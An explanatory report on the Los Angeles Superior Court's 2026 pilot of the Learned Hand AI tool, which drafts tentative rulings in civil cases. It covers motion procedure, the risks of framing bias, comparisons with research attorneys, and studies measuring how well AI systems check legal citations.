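# The Los Angeles Superior Court's pilot of the Learned Hand AI tool in civil cases

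## The court, civil motions and the terms of the pilot

Learned Hand is an artificial intelligence tool for judges that summarises the parties' filings, researches the law and drafts rulings. In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began a pilot of about a year with six civil judges and the lawyers who assist them. Public information about the pilot comes from a press release by the company, statements by court officials and a few news reports, one of which draws on the contract. These sources agree on the basic terms but conflict on more important points, including whether the tool works only on motions that judges have already decided.

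### The court and its civil division

In California, a superior court is the trial court for a whole county, and almost every lawsuit or prosecution under state law begins in one. The Los Angeles court has nearly 600 judicial officers (judges, plus commissioners and referees who exercise a judge's powers) in 36 courthouses, and it receives about 1.2 million new cases a year. Those round numbers come from Learned Hand's press release of 18 March 2026. Older figures from the court are mostly similar. In Advocate Magazine in February 2025, Lawrence Riff and Yvette Verastegui, two of the court's supervising judges, reported 582 authorised positions for judicial officers and 1.251 million filings in the last fiscal year. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County's *Adopted Budget Fiscal Year 2025-2026* lists only 510 authorised judicial positions, perhaps because it counts commissioners and referees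 elsewhere.

Most of those filings fall outside the pilot. The total includes criminal, family, juvenile, probate, mental health and traffic cases, according to Stanford's *Superior Court of Los Angeles County*. The civil division received 260,000 new cases in the 2023–24 fiscal year, about a fifth of the total, and has more than 150 judicial officers, according to Riff and Verastegui. Its cases range from small claims, where people often appear without a lawyer, to complex business disputes and mass torts, in which many people sue over the same harm. Evictions are a growing share of its cases.

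Civil cases are mostly about money or property, but the stakes can be personal. Sergio Tapia, the court's presiding judge, mentioned evictions, restraining orders and wrongful death suits at a lawyers' gathering in March 2026 (Pineda, 2026, *Beverly Hills Bar hosts civil court judges*). Civil filings rose 67% between 2022 and 2025, according to the same report.

Few of these cases reach trial. Tapia told Advocate Magazine that about 98% of civil cases ultimately settle. Judges still make many decisions along the way. The court resolved about 72,000 "unlimited" civil cases (those over larger sums) in 2023, and they had an average of 9.4 hearings each. Some hearings dealt with scheduling and other administrative matters, and others dealt with motions. For many litigants, a ruling on a motion is the closest they will get to a judgment on the merits.

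### The path of a civil motion

A motion is a party's written request that the judge decide a particular question in a case. Some motions are minor, such as a request for more time, while others can end the case. In a demurrer, a defendant argues that a complaint states no valid legal claim, even if all its facts are true. In a motion for summary judgment, a party asks the judge to end a case, or part of it, without trial because no material fact is in real dispute.

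Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor and sues the supermarket. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the supermarket moves for summary judgment. It files a brief with its legal argument, a list of the facts it considers undisputed, and the evidence for each one, such as cleaning logs, camera footage and extracts from sworn testimony. The shopper then files an opposition, responding to each fact on the list and adding evidence, perhaps from a witness who saw the puddle an hour before the fall. The supermarket files the final brief, a reply. State law sets the deadlines for these papers by counting back from the hearing date.

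The file then goes to a research attorney, a lawyer on the judge's staff who is employed by the court to read filings, research the law and draft memos or rulings. In the supermarket case, this lawyer would check whether the evidence supports the facts that each side asserts and whether the cases cited in the briefs support the points they are cited for. The attorney often writes a bench memo, an internal document that sets out the facts, issues and law of the motion, but may instead draft the ruling itself.

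The judge uses this to prepare a tentative ruling, a provisional written decision that the parties usually receive before the hearing. The lawyers can see from it which way the judge is leaning and which points they need to address. The losing side may accept it, in which case nobody has to attend the hearing. Otherwise both sides argue, and the judge adopts the tentative ruling, changes it, or takes more time to think. Only the final order is binding. If the supermarket wins, the case is over unless the shopper appeals. If it loses, the case heads for trial or, more probably, a settlement.

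Learned Hand is used between the last brief and the tentative ruling, the stage at which research attorneys also work. The court cites this overlap in defending the pilot. Its chief spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., told the Los Angeles Times that judges have "long been supported by research attorneys and law clerks" who summarise, research, analyse and help to draft. Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reproduced his remarks.

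John Kralik, a retired judge of the same court and a critic of the pilot, thinks the comparison leaves out the relationship between judge and research attorney that makes the arrangement work. In *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), he points out that a research attorney answers to a particular judge, who can train the attorney, ignore the work or ask for someone else. He threw out some research attorneys' memos because he "didn't need a third bad brief" on top of the parties' two. He came to trust others, and his last research attorney based her approach on what she knew of his views. How much a judge relies on a memo has therefore always varied with who wrote it. A judge new to an AI tool has no such history with it and must build one over successive drafts.

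### Language models and hallucinations

Learned Hand runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). A language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. By repeating that prediction, it can write a summary, an answer or a whole draft ruling. If the input includes the filings in a case, the model can draw on them as it writes. But the basic process does not guarantee that the output is true, and a fluent sentence may have no basis in the case file or the law.

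A hallucination is false content from a language model, such as an invented case or a misdescribed holding (the point of law that a court decided). Invented cases are fairly easy to catch, because a search of a legal database turns up nothing. A wrong description of a real case is harder to catch, because the citation is valid and someone has to read the opinion to find the error. Human lawyers also overstate precedents, so judges' staff had reason to check citations long before language models arrived.

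CalMatters reported in May 2026 that the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented nearly 90 cases since August 2024, in state or federal courts based in California, in which someone made a mistake while using AI. Most of the people responsible were lawyers or litigants representing themselves. One Los Angeles lawyer was fined $10,000 for citing cases that do not exist. The US Senate also investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over decisions drafted with generative AI that contained serious factual errors. Charlotin's count covers many different tools and includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI in general, or Learned Hand in particular, makes errors.

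### The company and the court's leaders

Shlomo Klapper started Learned Hand in 2024, according to *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, KFI AM 640's summary of the Los Angeles Times report. He had been a law clerk on the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit and a litigator at the firm Quinn Emanuel, according to Daily Journal's *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (2026). CalMatters reports that he also worked at Palantir, the surveillance technology company. Learned Hand is apparently named after the twentieth-century American judge, who sat on the Second Circuit.

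The company builds its product for judges rather than law firms. In its press release, it says it is the only AI company built exclusively for the judiciary and lists the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states as users. The list does not show how well the product performs in those courts. Klapper justifies the business by arguing that courts have too few staff for their current work and that AI will bring them more lawsuits. He told CalMatters that the only remedy he sees is an AI clerk for every judge and every staff attorney.

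Tapia, a former public defender and criminal court judge, leads the court as presiding judge. The judges elected him for the 2025–26 term, according to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court elects new leadership* (2024), and that term ends shortly before the pilot does. David Slayton, the executive officer and clerk of court, heads the administration. Riff supervises the civil division, where the testing takes place. Judges as a group had little to do with the terms because ethical limits keep them out of contract negotiations, Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters.

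### Dates, participants and price

The pilot began in February 2026, but the company did not announce the partnership until Wednesday 18 March, the day the Los Angeles Times published its own report. The company's release gives no starting date. Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) put the start in February, and CalMatters later did the same. Much of the other coverage repeats the Times, so many articles may agree on a detail without independently confirming it.

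The release describes the participants only as "a group of select judicial officers". Slayton told CalMatters that they were six judges and their research attorneys; the Times had reported about six judges. Six is at most 4% of the civil division's bench. The court has not described in its public statements how it chose them. This matters for generalising from their experience, since judges who are keen on a new tool may use it differently from colleagues who are not.

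KFI AM 640 cites the Times as saying that the program should run into early 2027. That fits the one-year contract, worth roughly $300,000, that Riff discussed in a June podcast summarised in Daily Journal's *Not if, but when* (2026). CalMatters puts the price more exactly, at roughly $314,000. It also reports that the contract plans later tests in the criminal, family and probate divisions, though the court has so far used the tool only in civil work.

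The sum is about 0.03 per cent of the court's $1.075 billion budget for 2025–26, and less than one per cent of the $43.8 million budgeted for information technology, but it comes to about $52,000 for each of the six judges. CalMatters found that the Riverside County Superior Court has a $10,000 agreement to test the same product and has given seven attorneys access.

Part of the gap may reflect development work. The Daily Journal's summary of the podcast describes Learned Hand as a tool that the Los Angeles court "is developing", and a plan to test it in further divisions suggests more than a handful of user accounts. Kralik objects to this arrangement, arguing that if the court is testing a private company's product and supplying court files and staff time, the company should be paying the court. How strong his objection is depends on what the court gets for its money. Tailoring the tool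 to the court's own motions and procedures would be worth paying for, but it would be harder to justify paying for general improvements that the company can sell to other courts. The published accounts of the contract do not break down the fee.

The court presents the pilot as an inquiry. Tapia said in the March announcement that the court was evaluating new technologies to learn how they might help judges work "more efficiently and effectively", and that the tool would not replace or compromise judicial decision-making. Jessner spoke of a duty to explore whether AI has any place in the judges' work. The Times also reported a hope that the technology would help clear backlogs, and Riff links the wait for a hearing to the limited capacity of research attorneys. Klapper is much less tentative than the judges. He said in remarks quoted by KFI AM 640 that "the system is drowning, and the flood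 hasn't even started", and he treats the need for the tool as settled.

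## Which tasks judges give to the tool

Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters in May 2026 that judges in the pilot use Learned Hand mainly to do legal research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. The motions include requests for summary judgment and for approval of class-action settlements, according to KFI AM 640.

Court staff already do all three jobs. The Los Angeles Superior Court's recruitment page for law clerks, the grade below research attorney, lists nearly the same tasks as Slayton did: legal research, summarising motions and recommending how the judge should rule.

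### Research, summaries and drafts

Legal research on a motion means finding the statutes and past decisions that govern it and working out how they apply. According to Learned Hand's March release, a judge or research attorney uploads the case papers, and the tool returns research and analysis arranged for that type of motion, with links to the case file. The results depend on choices made before they reach the judge. In the supermarket case, a search for decisions about how long a spill had been on the floor will turn up different precedents from a search about how often a shop must inspect its aisles. A judge who sees only one set of results may not realise there was another question to ask.

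A short summary replaces the judge's first reading of filings that can run to hundreds of pages. It covers what each side argues, what evidence it offers and where the two disagree. Staff have usually written these summaries, often as part of a bench memo. The main choice is what to leave out, which can be hard. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Tentative Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) illustrates the difficulty. The owner of a shopping centre wanted to evict a restaurant tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant's opposition relied on a little over 500 pages of exhibits without identifying the parts that mattered. Judge Michelle Kim refused to search them for those parts, reasoning that courts are entitled to help from counsel.

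A language model can process 500 pages quickly and might find a passage that helps the tenant. Including it in the summary would give the tenant a point missing from the tenant's own brief, while omitting it would respect Kim's view of what the parties owe the court, at the risk of missing something true. A research attorney can ask Kim which approach to take, but with an AI tool, someone has to decide in the instructions or the design, perhaps without realizing there is a choice to make.

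Of the tool's outputs, the draft tentative ruling goes furthest because it contains a result. Los Angeles Superior Court's job advertisement *Supervising Research Attorney* (2026) lists drafting such rulings among the duties, and San Luis Obispo Superior Court's *Senior Research Attorney* describes similar work. Learned Hand calls the tool's version a "first draft" on its website, according to a critical commentary in the Daily Journal. KFI AM 640 reports that the tool can also use samples of a judge's writing to structure the arguments and the ruling. Riverside's court does not use the tool for tentative rulings.

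A draft ruling includes provisional decisions about who wins, on what ground, and which arguments deserve an answer. The ground can matter as much as the result. If a judge rules that the shopper's complaint lacks detail, the shopper can usually add some and try again, but if the judge rules that the supermarket owed the shopper no legal duty, the case may be over. It therefore matters a great deal whether the judge chooses the outcome and the ground before asking for a draft or first sees them in the draft.

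### Preparing a case and deciding it

The court and the company both describe the tool's work as preparation, and much of the argument for the pilot depends on the distinction between preparing and deciding. The March release states that Learned Hand will assist with preparation while judges make the final decisions, but it attributes this line to Tapia in a highlighted quotation and to Klapper in the text.

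Preparing a case means collecting, arranging and explaining the material for a ruling, while deciding it means making a binding choice about which side prevails on each question and why. Only a judicial officer can make that choice binding, so formally neither a tool nor a research attorney ever decides a motion. But some of the choosing can happen well before the judicial officer rules.

A summary of the supermarket case could omit the witness who saw the puddle an hour before the fall. Even if the summary recommended nothing and every sentence in it were accurate, a judge who relied on it alone would probably rule for the supermarket, because without the witness there may appear to be no real dispute for a trial to settle. A judge who also read the shopper's opposition would learn about the witness.

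A slant in how a memo frames the question is harder to catch. A memo might ask whether the supermarket knew about the puddle, or whether it should have found the puddle in time. The first question favors the supermarket, since the shopper may have no proof that any employee saw the water. Checking the citations would not expose the slant, because both versions could cite real cases and quote the evidence correctly. The judge would have to compare the memo's question with the questions in the two briefs.

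A draft that grants the motion is only a proposal, and the judge can reject it. But if writing that draft counts as preparation, then preparation can include a complete answer with reasons. The distinction between preparing and deciding then shows who is responsible for a ruling, but little about who did the thinking behind it.

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, thinks this is already true of bench memos written by people. Her essay *Invisible Judgments* (2026) describes a ruling as the product of dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first, how to order the events and which precedent is most relevant. A law clerk makes many of these while writing a memo, and the judge makes more by accepting parts of it. No one records them. Dominguez Braswell argues that when the judge sits down to rule, "much of the deciding has already happened".

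Language models can make these choices harder to see because they set the chronology, frame the issue and select authorities within seconds, then return a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell considers this far more dangerous than hallucinations. The essay also proposes designing the tools to counter it. Before offering any analysis, a system could prompt the judge to frame the issue, then show that framing beside the parties' versions. It could also record the judge's first inclination and show it again at the end, so the judge can check whether the analysis ever tested it.

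Dominguez Braswell's essay is not about Learned Hand, and its remedies are untested proposals. Dominguez Braswell cites a study in which anchoring and framing influenced the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. (Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or conclusion on a later judgment, even when the person means to judge afresh.) The study is evidence that judges are susceptible to these effects, but it does not show that an AI memo sways them more than a clerk's does. Dominguez Braswell also warns that a poorly built checkpoint could reinforce a judge's first instinct.

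California's rules on AI also treat judges' adjudicative work separately without saying exactly what it includes. Standard 10.80, the state's guidance for judicial officers who use generative AI, covers any task within their "adjudicative role", according to an official comment published by California Courts (2025). ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* reports that the task force that wrote the standard did not define the phrase. Rule 10.430 covers court staff, whatever they use AI for, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025). If a research attorney asks the tool to summarise a motion, the court's policy under rule 10.430 applies. If the judge asks for the same summary in order to rule on the motion, the standard probably applies instead, although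 the summary and its possible faults are the same.

Slayton's public statements are hard to reconcile on this point. In the March release, he said that any exploration of AI was "limited to administrative or research support for judicial officers". The same release promised "analysis and drafting assistance", and two months later Slayton included tentative rulings in his list. The statements are consistent only if "research support" means everything that research attorneys do. People inside the court may use the phrase that way, since their research attorneys write analyses of motions and their clerks recommend rulings. Most people outside the court would assume that research support doesn't include writing the decision. The broad meaning fits the pilot better, but read that way, the phrase barely limits what judges may ask the tool to do.

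### The comparison with research attorneys

The court's main argument for the pilot is that clerks and research attorneys have long drafted for judges, the tool does the same work, and the judge still decides. If all of that is right, the tool doesn't change the judge's role. Oftring, the court's spokesman, drew roughly this conclusion when he said that such assistance "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making".

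The court's job descriptions support the claim about drafting. By law, the judge still decides, and officials say that judges in the pilot must review and edit a draft before adopting it. The claim that the tool does the same work needs qualifying. Its products look much like a research attorney's, and the court told CalMatters that it holds them to the same expectations, including accurate research and neutral writing. But judges also have reasons to rely on a research attorney beyond the quality of one memo.

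A research attorney, unlike the tool, is answerable to somebody. Research attorneys in Los Angeles work "under general judicial direction" for particular judges, according to a job advertisement from the Los Angeles Superior Court. They must belong to the state bar and have had two positive performance evaluations as clerks. Their supervisors give them feedback, coaching and, if necessary, corrective action. A judge can ask an attorney why a case is missing from a memo and expect the answer to affect the next one. An AI tool can produce an explanation on request, but it has no licence or job to lose. The court can complain to the company or end the contract, as it could with any supplier.

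Kralik, the retired judge, came to rely on a research attorney who understood his views. Samples of a judge's writing could help the tool match the judge's tone and way of organising a ruling, but they are a poor substitute for knowing what would persuade the judge in a new case. They might even make review harder, because a judge may be less suspicious of a weak argument written in their own style.

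It would be wrong to exaggerate this difference, because many judges must have received memos from clerks they barely knew. The court hires some law clerks before they have passed the bar examination, and a few before they have graduated. Clerks may work for several judges at once, and a coverage unit fills in during absences and vacancies. It is fair to compare the tool with the staff judges actually get, some of whom are inexperienced, and not only with an attorney they have trusted for years.

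The greatest difference between the tool and a research attorney is the number of judges each can affect. If one attorney habitually frames slip-and-fall cases in the defendant's favour, this affects only the few judges who receive that attorney's memos, while the same slant in a shared tool could affect every judge who uses it. That number is small with six judges but would grow as more joined. A litigant assigned to a different judge might then still get a memo with the same slant.

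Klapper told CalMatters that his product may well be biased but that people can test it, which he considers its advantage over humans. A court could give the tool the same motion many times, changing one detail each time, and see whether the result changed. It could not do that with a research attorney, who would remember the earlier versions. A correction to a shared tool would also reach every courtroom at once. So far, though, this advantage is theoretical. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May it had not published the results.

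The court's best reply to all these objections is that the research attorneys are still there, using the tool alongside the judges. A judge who doesn't trust the software can still trust the attorney who has checked its work and who remains accountable in the usual ways. On this account, Learned Hand assists the staff rather than replacing them. The reply is good as long as the attorneys read the filings independently. It is much weaker if they come to start from the tool's draft and correct only what looks wrong, or if judges go straight to the tool when staff are busy.

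Even then, the comparison with human staff would not show that drafting by others is harmless. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, fears that an AI-generated tentative ruling will influence judges who have not yet formed their own view. In remarks quoted by KFI AM 640, he also said this of one prepared by a judicial assistant or law clerk. If he is right, the court has long accepted some of this risk in return for help from staff. Whether it should accept more depends on how good the drafts are and how carefully judges read them.

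### The weight of a tentative ruling

A draft's influence also depends on what happens after the judge issues a tentative ruling. California Courts' *Rule 3.1308. Tentative rulings* (2026) gives courts that issue tentative rulings on civil motions two main options. In one, the court publishes the ruling by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing, and a party who wants to argue has until 4 p.m. to notify the court and the other side. If nobody does so and the court has not asked for argument, the tentative ruling becomes the court's ruling. In the other, the parties need not give notice, and the ruling does not become final until the hearing.

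*Tentative Rulings in California Trial Courts* (Konik, 2014) compared practice across the state and found that Los Angeles appeared to use the procedure without notice, with variations between departments. This procedure gives the parties more protection, but a tentative ruling can still become an order without argument. In the 2024 eviction case, Kim's department told the parties that the court might adopt the ruling as it stood if they neither accepted it by email nor came to the hearing.

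That ruling was already complete. It dealt with the tenant's objections to the evidence, addressed each defence and awarded the landlord $168,501.19 and possession of the premises. Only the heading and a notice at the end marked it as provisional. Many tentative rulings are much shorter. In Konik's sample, mostly of rulings issued between October 2012 and February 2013, those from Los Angeles averaged 366 words and ranged from six to 2,639. An AI tool is presumably more useful for the long ones.

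Practitioners do not expect judges to change a tentative ruling much. *Tentative Rulings and Hearings in Sacramento Civil Court*, a guide from the Sacramento County Public Law Library, tells litigants that it is "very rare for judges to change their mind", although it does happen. Konik quotes a 1996 article for lawyers that makes the same point. These are impressions rather than counts, and judges might rarely change their minds because they were usually right the first time. Shatz, writing about California's appeal courts, argues that issuing a tentative opinion does not make justices less willing to reconsider, and refers to statistics showing that they still alter opinions after argument. Appeal courts have more time for each case, so the figures may not apply to a busy trial court.

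The hearing is still a safeguard, because the losing lawyer has a strong incentive to find the mistake in the draft. California's appeal courts have recognised a right to oral argument on summary judgment motions and demurrers, according to the California Law Revision Commission's *Oral Argument in Civil Procedure* (2004). But two judges in San Diego County in 2001 and 2002, and three in Orange County in early 2004, refused to hear argument on motions, and the state's Judicial Council had to intervene.

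Konik doubts that publishing a tentative ruling makes a judge much more committed to it. He argues that many judges draft a ruling before the hearing anyway, so any bias from writing it would exist even if they kept the draft private. This argument is persuasive when the judge has worked through the papers to write the draft, but less so when a clerk or software has supplied a finished draft and the judge has yet to do the same work.

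A tentative ruling can raise questions without announcing a winner. Judge Shirley Hufstedler, who is widely credited with introducing tentative rulings while sitting in the Los Angeles court in the mid-1960s, used hers in close cases to list questions for the lawyers. Rule 3.1308 still allows a court to identify issues for further argument. A judge who worried about being led to a conclusion could ask Learned Hand for a draft that lists questions instead of proposing a result.

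## How the tool builds and checks a draft

Learned Hand turns the papers in a case into a draft in a series of steps, checking citations along the way. Most public information about these steps comes from the company. The fullest account is Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, a legal software directory entry that reads like the vendor's own description. Learned Hand's March press release describes some of the same steps. Independent sources confirm only a few points. CalMatters reported which companies' language models the tool uses, and court officials have said what kinds of work it does for their staff.

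An invented case illustrates each step. A bakery signs a written contract to buy an oven for $60,000, with $20,000 due on signing, $20,000 by 1 April and the rest once the supplier has installed the oven in May. The oven never arrives, and the bakery sues for breach of contract. It attaches the contract to its complaint and alleges that it made the first payment. In paragraph 14, it also alleges that the supplier sent an email on 28 March refusing to deliver. In California, anyone who sues on a contract must allege that they kept their own side of it or had an excuse. The supplier files a demurrer, arguing that the bakery has alleged neither because it never claims to have paid the April instalment. In its opposition, the bakery relies on the email as its excuse.

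### From the case file to the draft

Court staff first upload the papers, or the software copies them from the court's case management system. Legaltech Hub lists both methods, while the release mentions only uploading. For the bakery, the papers would be the complaint and contract, the demurrer, the opposition and the supplier's reply. If somebody left out the contract, the tool would have only the parties' descriptions of it.

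The tool then extracts the relevant facts. A judge would presumably see a short chronology of the contract, the first payment, the email and the missed delivery, with links to the file. On a demurrer, the judge mainly considers the facts in the complaint and its attachments. If the supplier wrote in its brief that the bakery had run out of money by March, the tool should leave that out or mark it as coming from outside the complaint, even if it might be important at trial.

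Next, the tool identifies the disputed issues and arranges each side's arguments. The main issue here is whether the complaint gives a good excuse for the missed payment. If the supplier also argued that the email only warned of a delay, that might be a second issue. A judge who read the list of issues before the draft could notice early if the tool had picked the wrong question.

According to Legaltech Hub, the analysis then follows the standard for that type of motion in that court. On a demurrer, the judge assumes that the bakery's factual allegations are true. The supplier may deny sending the email, but the judge must set that denial aside for now and ask only whether the alleged refusal would excuse the bakery from paying. California law generally excuses a party from performing once the other side has clearly refused to, so the demurrer should fail. On a motion for summary judgment,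 the bakery would probably have to produce the email or other evidence of it.

After the citation checks, the tool can generate a research memo, an analysis of the issues or a proposed order. In the bakery's case, it might draft a tentative ruling that overrules (rejects) the demurrer and lets the lawsuit continue. The sentence about the email would link to paragraph 14, and the rule about refusals would link to a court decision. The judge could ask follow-up questions, such as whether it matters that the supplier refused before the April payment was due. The judge could then edit the draft in the tool or export it to Word. The earlier checks do not cover any sentence the judge rewrites in Word.

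The uses Slayton listed match the last part of this process, and CalMatters reports that attorneys in Riverside mainly use the tool to draft research memos. There is much less outside evidence about the intermediate steps, such as how reliably the tool extracts facts or recognises issues.

### Models, legal sources and writing samples

The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the published descriptions do not explain which model does what. Using several models could allow one to check another's work, though this is a guess at the developer's reasons. Dividing the work into steps makes checking easier, because it is easier to compare a list of facts with a complaint than to check a finished ruling. But if the tool misses paragraph 14 when it extracts the facts, the later steps will go ahead without the email, and the draft may look just as thorough.

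Based on the release, judges appear to need only to upload the papers to get a draft, without writing prompts (typed instructions to a language model), and to type only when they ask follow-up questions. This should make the results depend less on each judge's skill with prompts. But somebody still has to write the instructions for each type of motion, and if the company writes them, it also decides how the tool approaches a demurrer.

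In *the tool followed my instructions*, Schlegel describes the same problem as seen by a judge who wrote the instructions. The tool "stayed inside the frame I gave it". Schlegel mostly approves, not wanting software that invents issues, but adds that an experienced law clerk can see "the question behind the question". A judge using a ready-made workflow may not even know what frame the tool started from.

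The sources available to the tool matter as much as its instructions. A general chatbot can draw on anything it learned in training and often on the open web. Legal research products usually search a closed collection of statutes and decisions and pass the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of research products, specialised legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information.

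Learned Hand draws facts only from the case file, and the release says every output will link back to it. Neither the release nor Legaltech Hub names the database the tool uses for legal research. A tool limited to a closed database cannot find decisions missing from it, so a court would want to know how complete the database is and how quickly new decisions are added.

Accounts differ on how the tool uses the judge's writing samples. KFI AM 640, in its summary of the Los Angeles Times report, says they help with structure and drafting, but the Times itself, in a sentence that Briefly reproduces, says they help to "reach conclusions". The Times's wording may be loose. If it is accurate, though, a judge who has often ruled for defendants might receive a draft that leans towards the oven supplier.

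In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel suggests a sequence that would reduce this risk. The judge would review the record and a neutral bench memo, then set a preliminary direction, before the system unlocked its drafting tools. Past opinions would serve as models of tone and style for a decision the judge had already made. Neither Learned Hand's release nor Legaltech Hub describes such a lock.

### Three checks on a citation

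According to the release, the tool makes "multiple verification passes". KFI AM 640 reports that the company's website calls the checking process "Deep Verify" and says it compares every sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites. Legaltech Hub lists three citation checks that the tool applies to both its own output and the parties' filings.

Suppose the bakery's draft cites an appeal decision, at page 412, for the rule that a clear refusal to perform excuses the other side from paying. Software can check that the case exists and is named correctly by looking it up in a database. Checking the page number requires a copy of the decision with the official page numbers.

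The remaining check is whether the decision supports the rule. Page 412 might only describe the losing side's argument, or the buyer in that case might already have been behind on payments when the seller refused to deliver. Only a person who reads the decision, or a model that does the same job well, can catch such problems. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had encountered this problem in AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases. Asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, such a tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not contain what is attributed to it.

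The law firm Steptoe warns that a link proves only that a source exists. The source may not support the sentence that cites it, may no longer be good law or may not fit the facts of the case. Links help with checking all three, if someone follows them.

Automatic checking is improving, but it is still far from reliable in the published tests. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested several AI systems on 390 examples. These were drawn from 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, half of them with planted citation errors, and 300 statements of what a case decided, which language models had written and which were mostly wrong. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of the errors, more than any other system. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error.

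GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misdescribed holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figure largely to access, because only Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers for many cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which they tested in a different set-up, raised fewer false alarms (76.1% of its flags were correct) but found only 62.8% of the errors.

A company that paid for a commercial database could therefore expect to do better on page references, but models often miss wrong page numbers even when they have the text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the point. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error at least 93% of the time. When the case was right but the page number was wrong, they detected the error 37–61%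 of the time in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. The lower range is probably the better guide to a draft ruling, which resembles an opinion more than a brief.

In one of Verma's examples, the text quoted a decision on how to read statements to investors, but the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a supporting passage. For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave a similar explanation, claiming that the page expressly contained words that were not there. A research attorney who read the explanation instead of the page would be falsely reassured.

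A ruling might have 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on court opinions, the checker would on average catch slightly more than one of the two errors and wrongly flag about five of the 38 good citations. A stricter prompt would catch slightly more errors and wrongly flag about seven good citations. A patient attorney could check that many flags, but one who kept finding nothing wrong might start to ignore them.

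These numbers do not measure Deep Verify. Both studies used artificial errors and models that companies have since replaced, and some of Verma's altered citations may still have supported the point by chance. But the results do suggest caution about "multiple verification passes", because a second pass could well miss the same errors as the first, even if it used another company's model. Two checks that each miss 40% of errors would together miss only 16% if their mistakes were independent, but GPT-5 often accepted a page merely because it was on the right topic, and all the models did much worse when the wrong page came from the right case.

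### Errors that pass every check

A draft can pass all three citation checks and still be wrong. Suppose the tool recommends accepting the supplier's demurrer and cites a decision requiring anyone who sues on a contract to allege their own performance. The case is real, the page is right and the court did hold that. But the draft leaves out the decisions that excuse performance when the other party has refused to perform. The checks miss this omission because they cover only the cases a draft cites.

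A missed fact can do the same damage, as with the witness left out of the supermarket summary. The draft might correctly state, with a link to the complaint, that the bakery never claims to have made the April payment, but leave out paragraph 14. Checking every sentence against its source will not reveal the omission, because that check covers only what the draft includes. To find what is missing, someone has to go through each paragraph of the complaint and each argument in the opposition and check whether the draft deals with it.

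The draft could also apply the wrong standard. It might correctly note that there is no evidence the supplier sent the email, and reject the bakery's excuse for that reason, even though evidence is irrelevant on a demurrer. Legaltech Hub describes analysis tailored to each motion type, which suggests that the company has tried to prevent this mistake. A draft could also cite contract law perfectly but make the related mistake of ending the case too early. Even if the bakery had forgotten to mention the email in its complaint, a judge would normally let it add the allegation and try again.

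Finally, a later court may have overruled a decision that the draft cites correctly. Legaltech Hub does not list a check for this, although the product may include one. Public databases are of limited help with this problem. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener, the free collection of court opinions used in their tests, does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a broader test of reliability that would cover many of these errors. Under this test, a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it supports it in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. The test would also count relevant authority that the model left out. This is a position paper rather than an experiment, and the test would take a lot of work to apply, since somebody has to know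 what the draft should have cited.

In court, the opposing party often supplies that knowledge. The bakery's lawyer would almost certainly point to paragraph 14 and cite a decision about refusals, and the tool could find both in the opposition brief. Klapper also wants the tool to flag when lawyers "bend the truth", in Ambrogi's phrase. That would help with a brief that misdescribes a case, but it would help less if the bakery's owner had no lawyer and filed an opposition that never mentioned the email. An omission by the tool would then be much harder to notice.

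### Accuracy in tests of legal AI

According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. These counts do not show how often AI tools make errors, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most incidents reported earlier involved consumer chatbots rather than commercial research products. Controlled tests are more informative about specialised tools.

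In the best-known test, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford used a preregistered method to put legal questions to commercial research tools that used retrieval, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. In a separate study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of questions. The Stanford result showed that retrieval reduces errors without eliminating them, but it is mostly out of date as a measure of today's products.

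Vals AI's report of October 2025 was more favourable. It covered three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, with answers collected in July 2025. Large law firms contributed 200 questions about American law with model answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and clarity for 10%.

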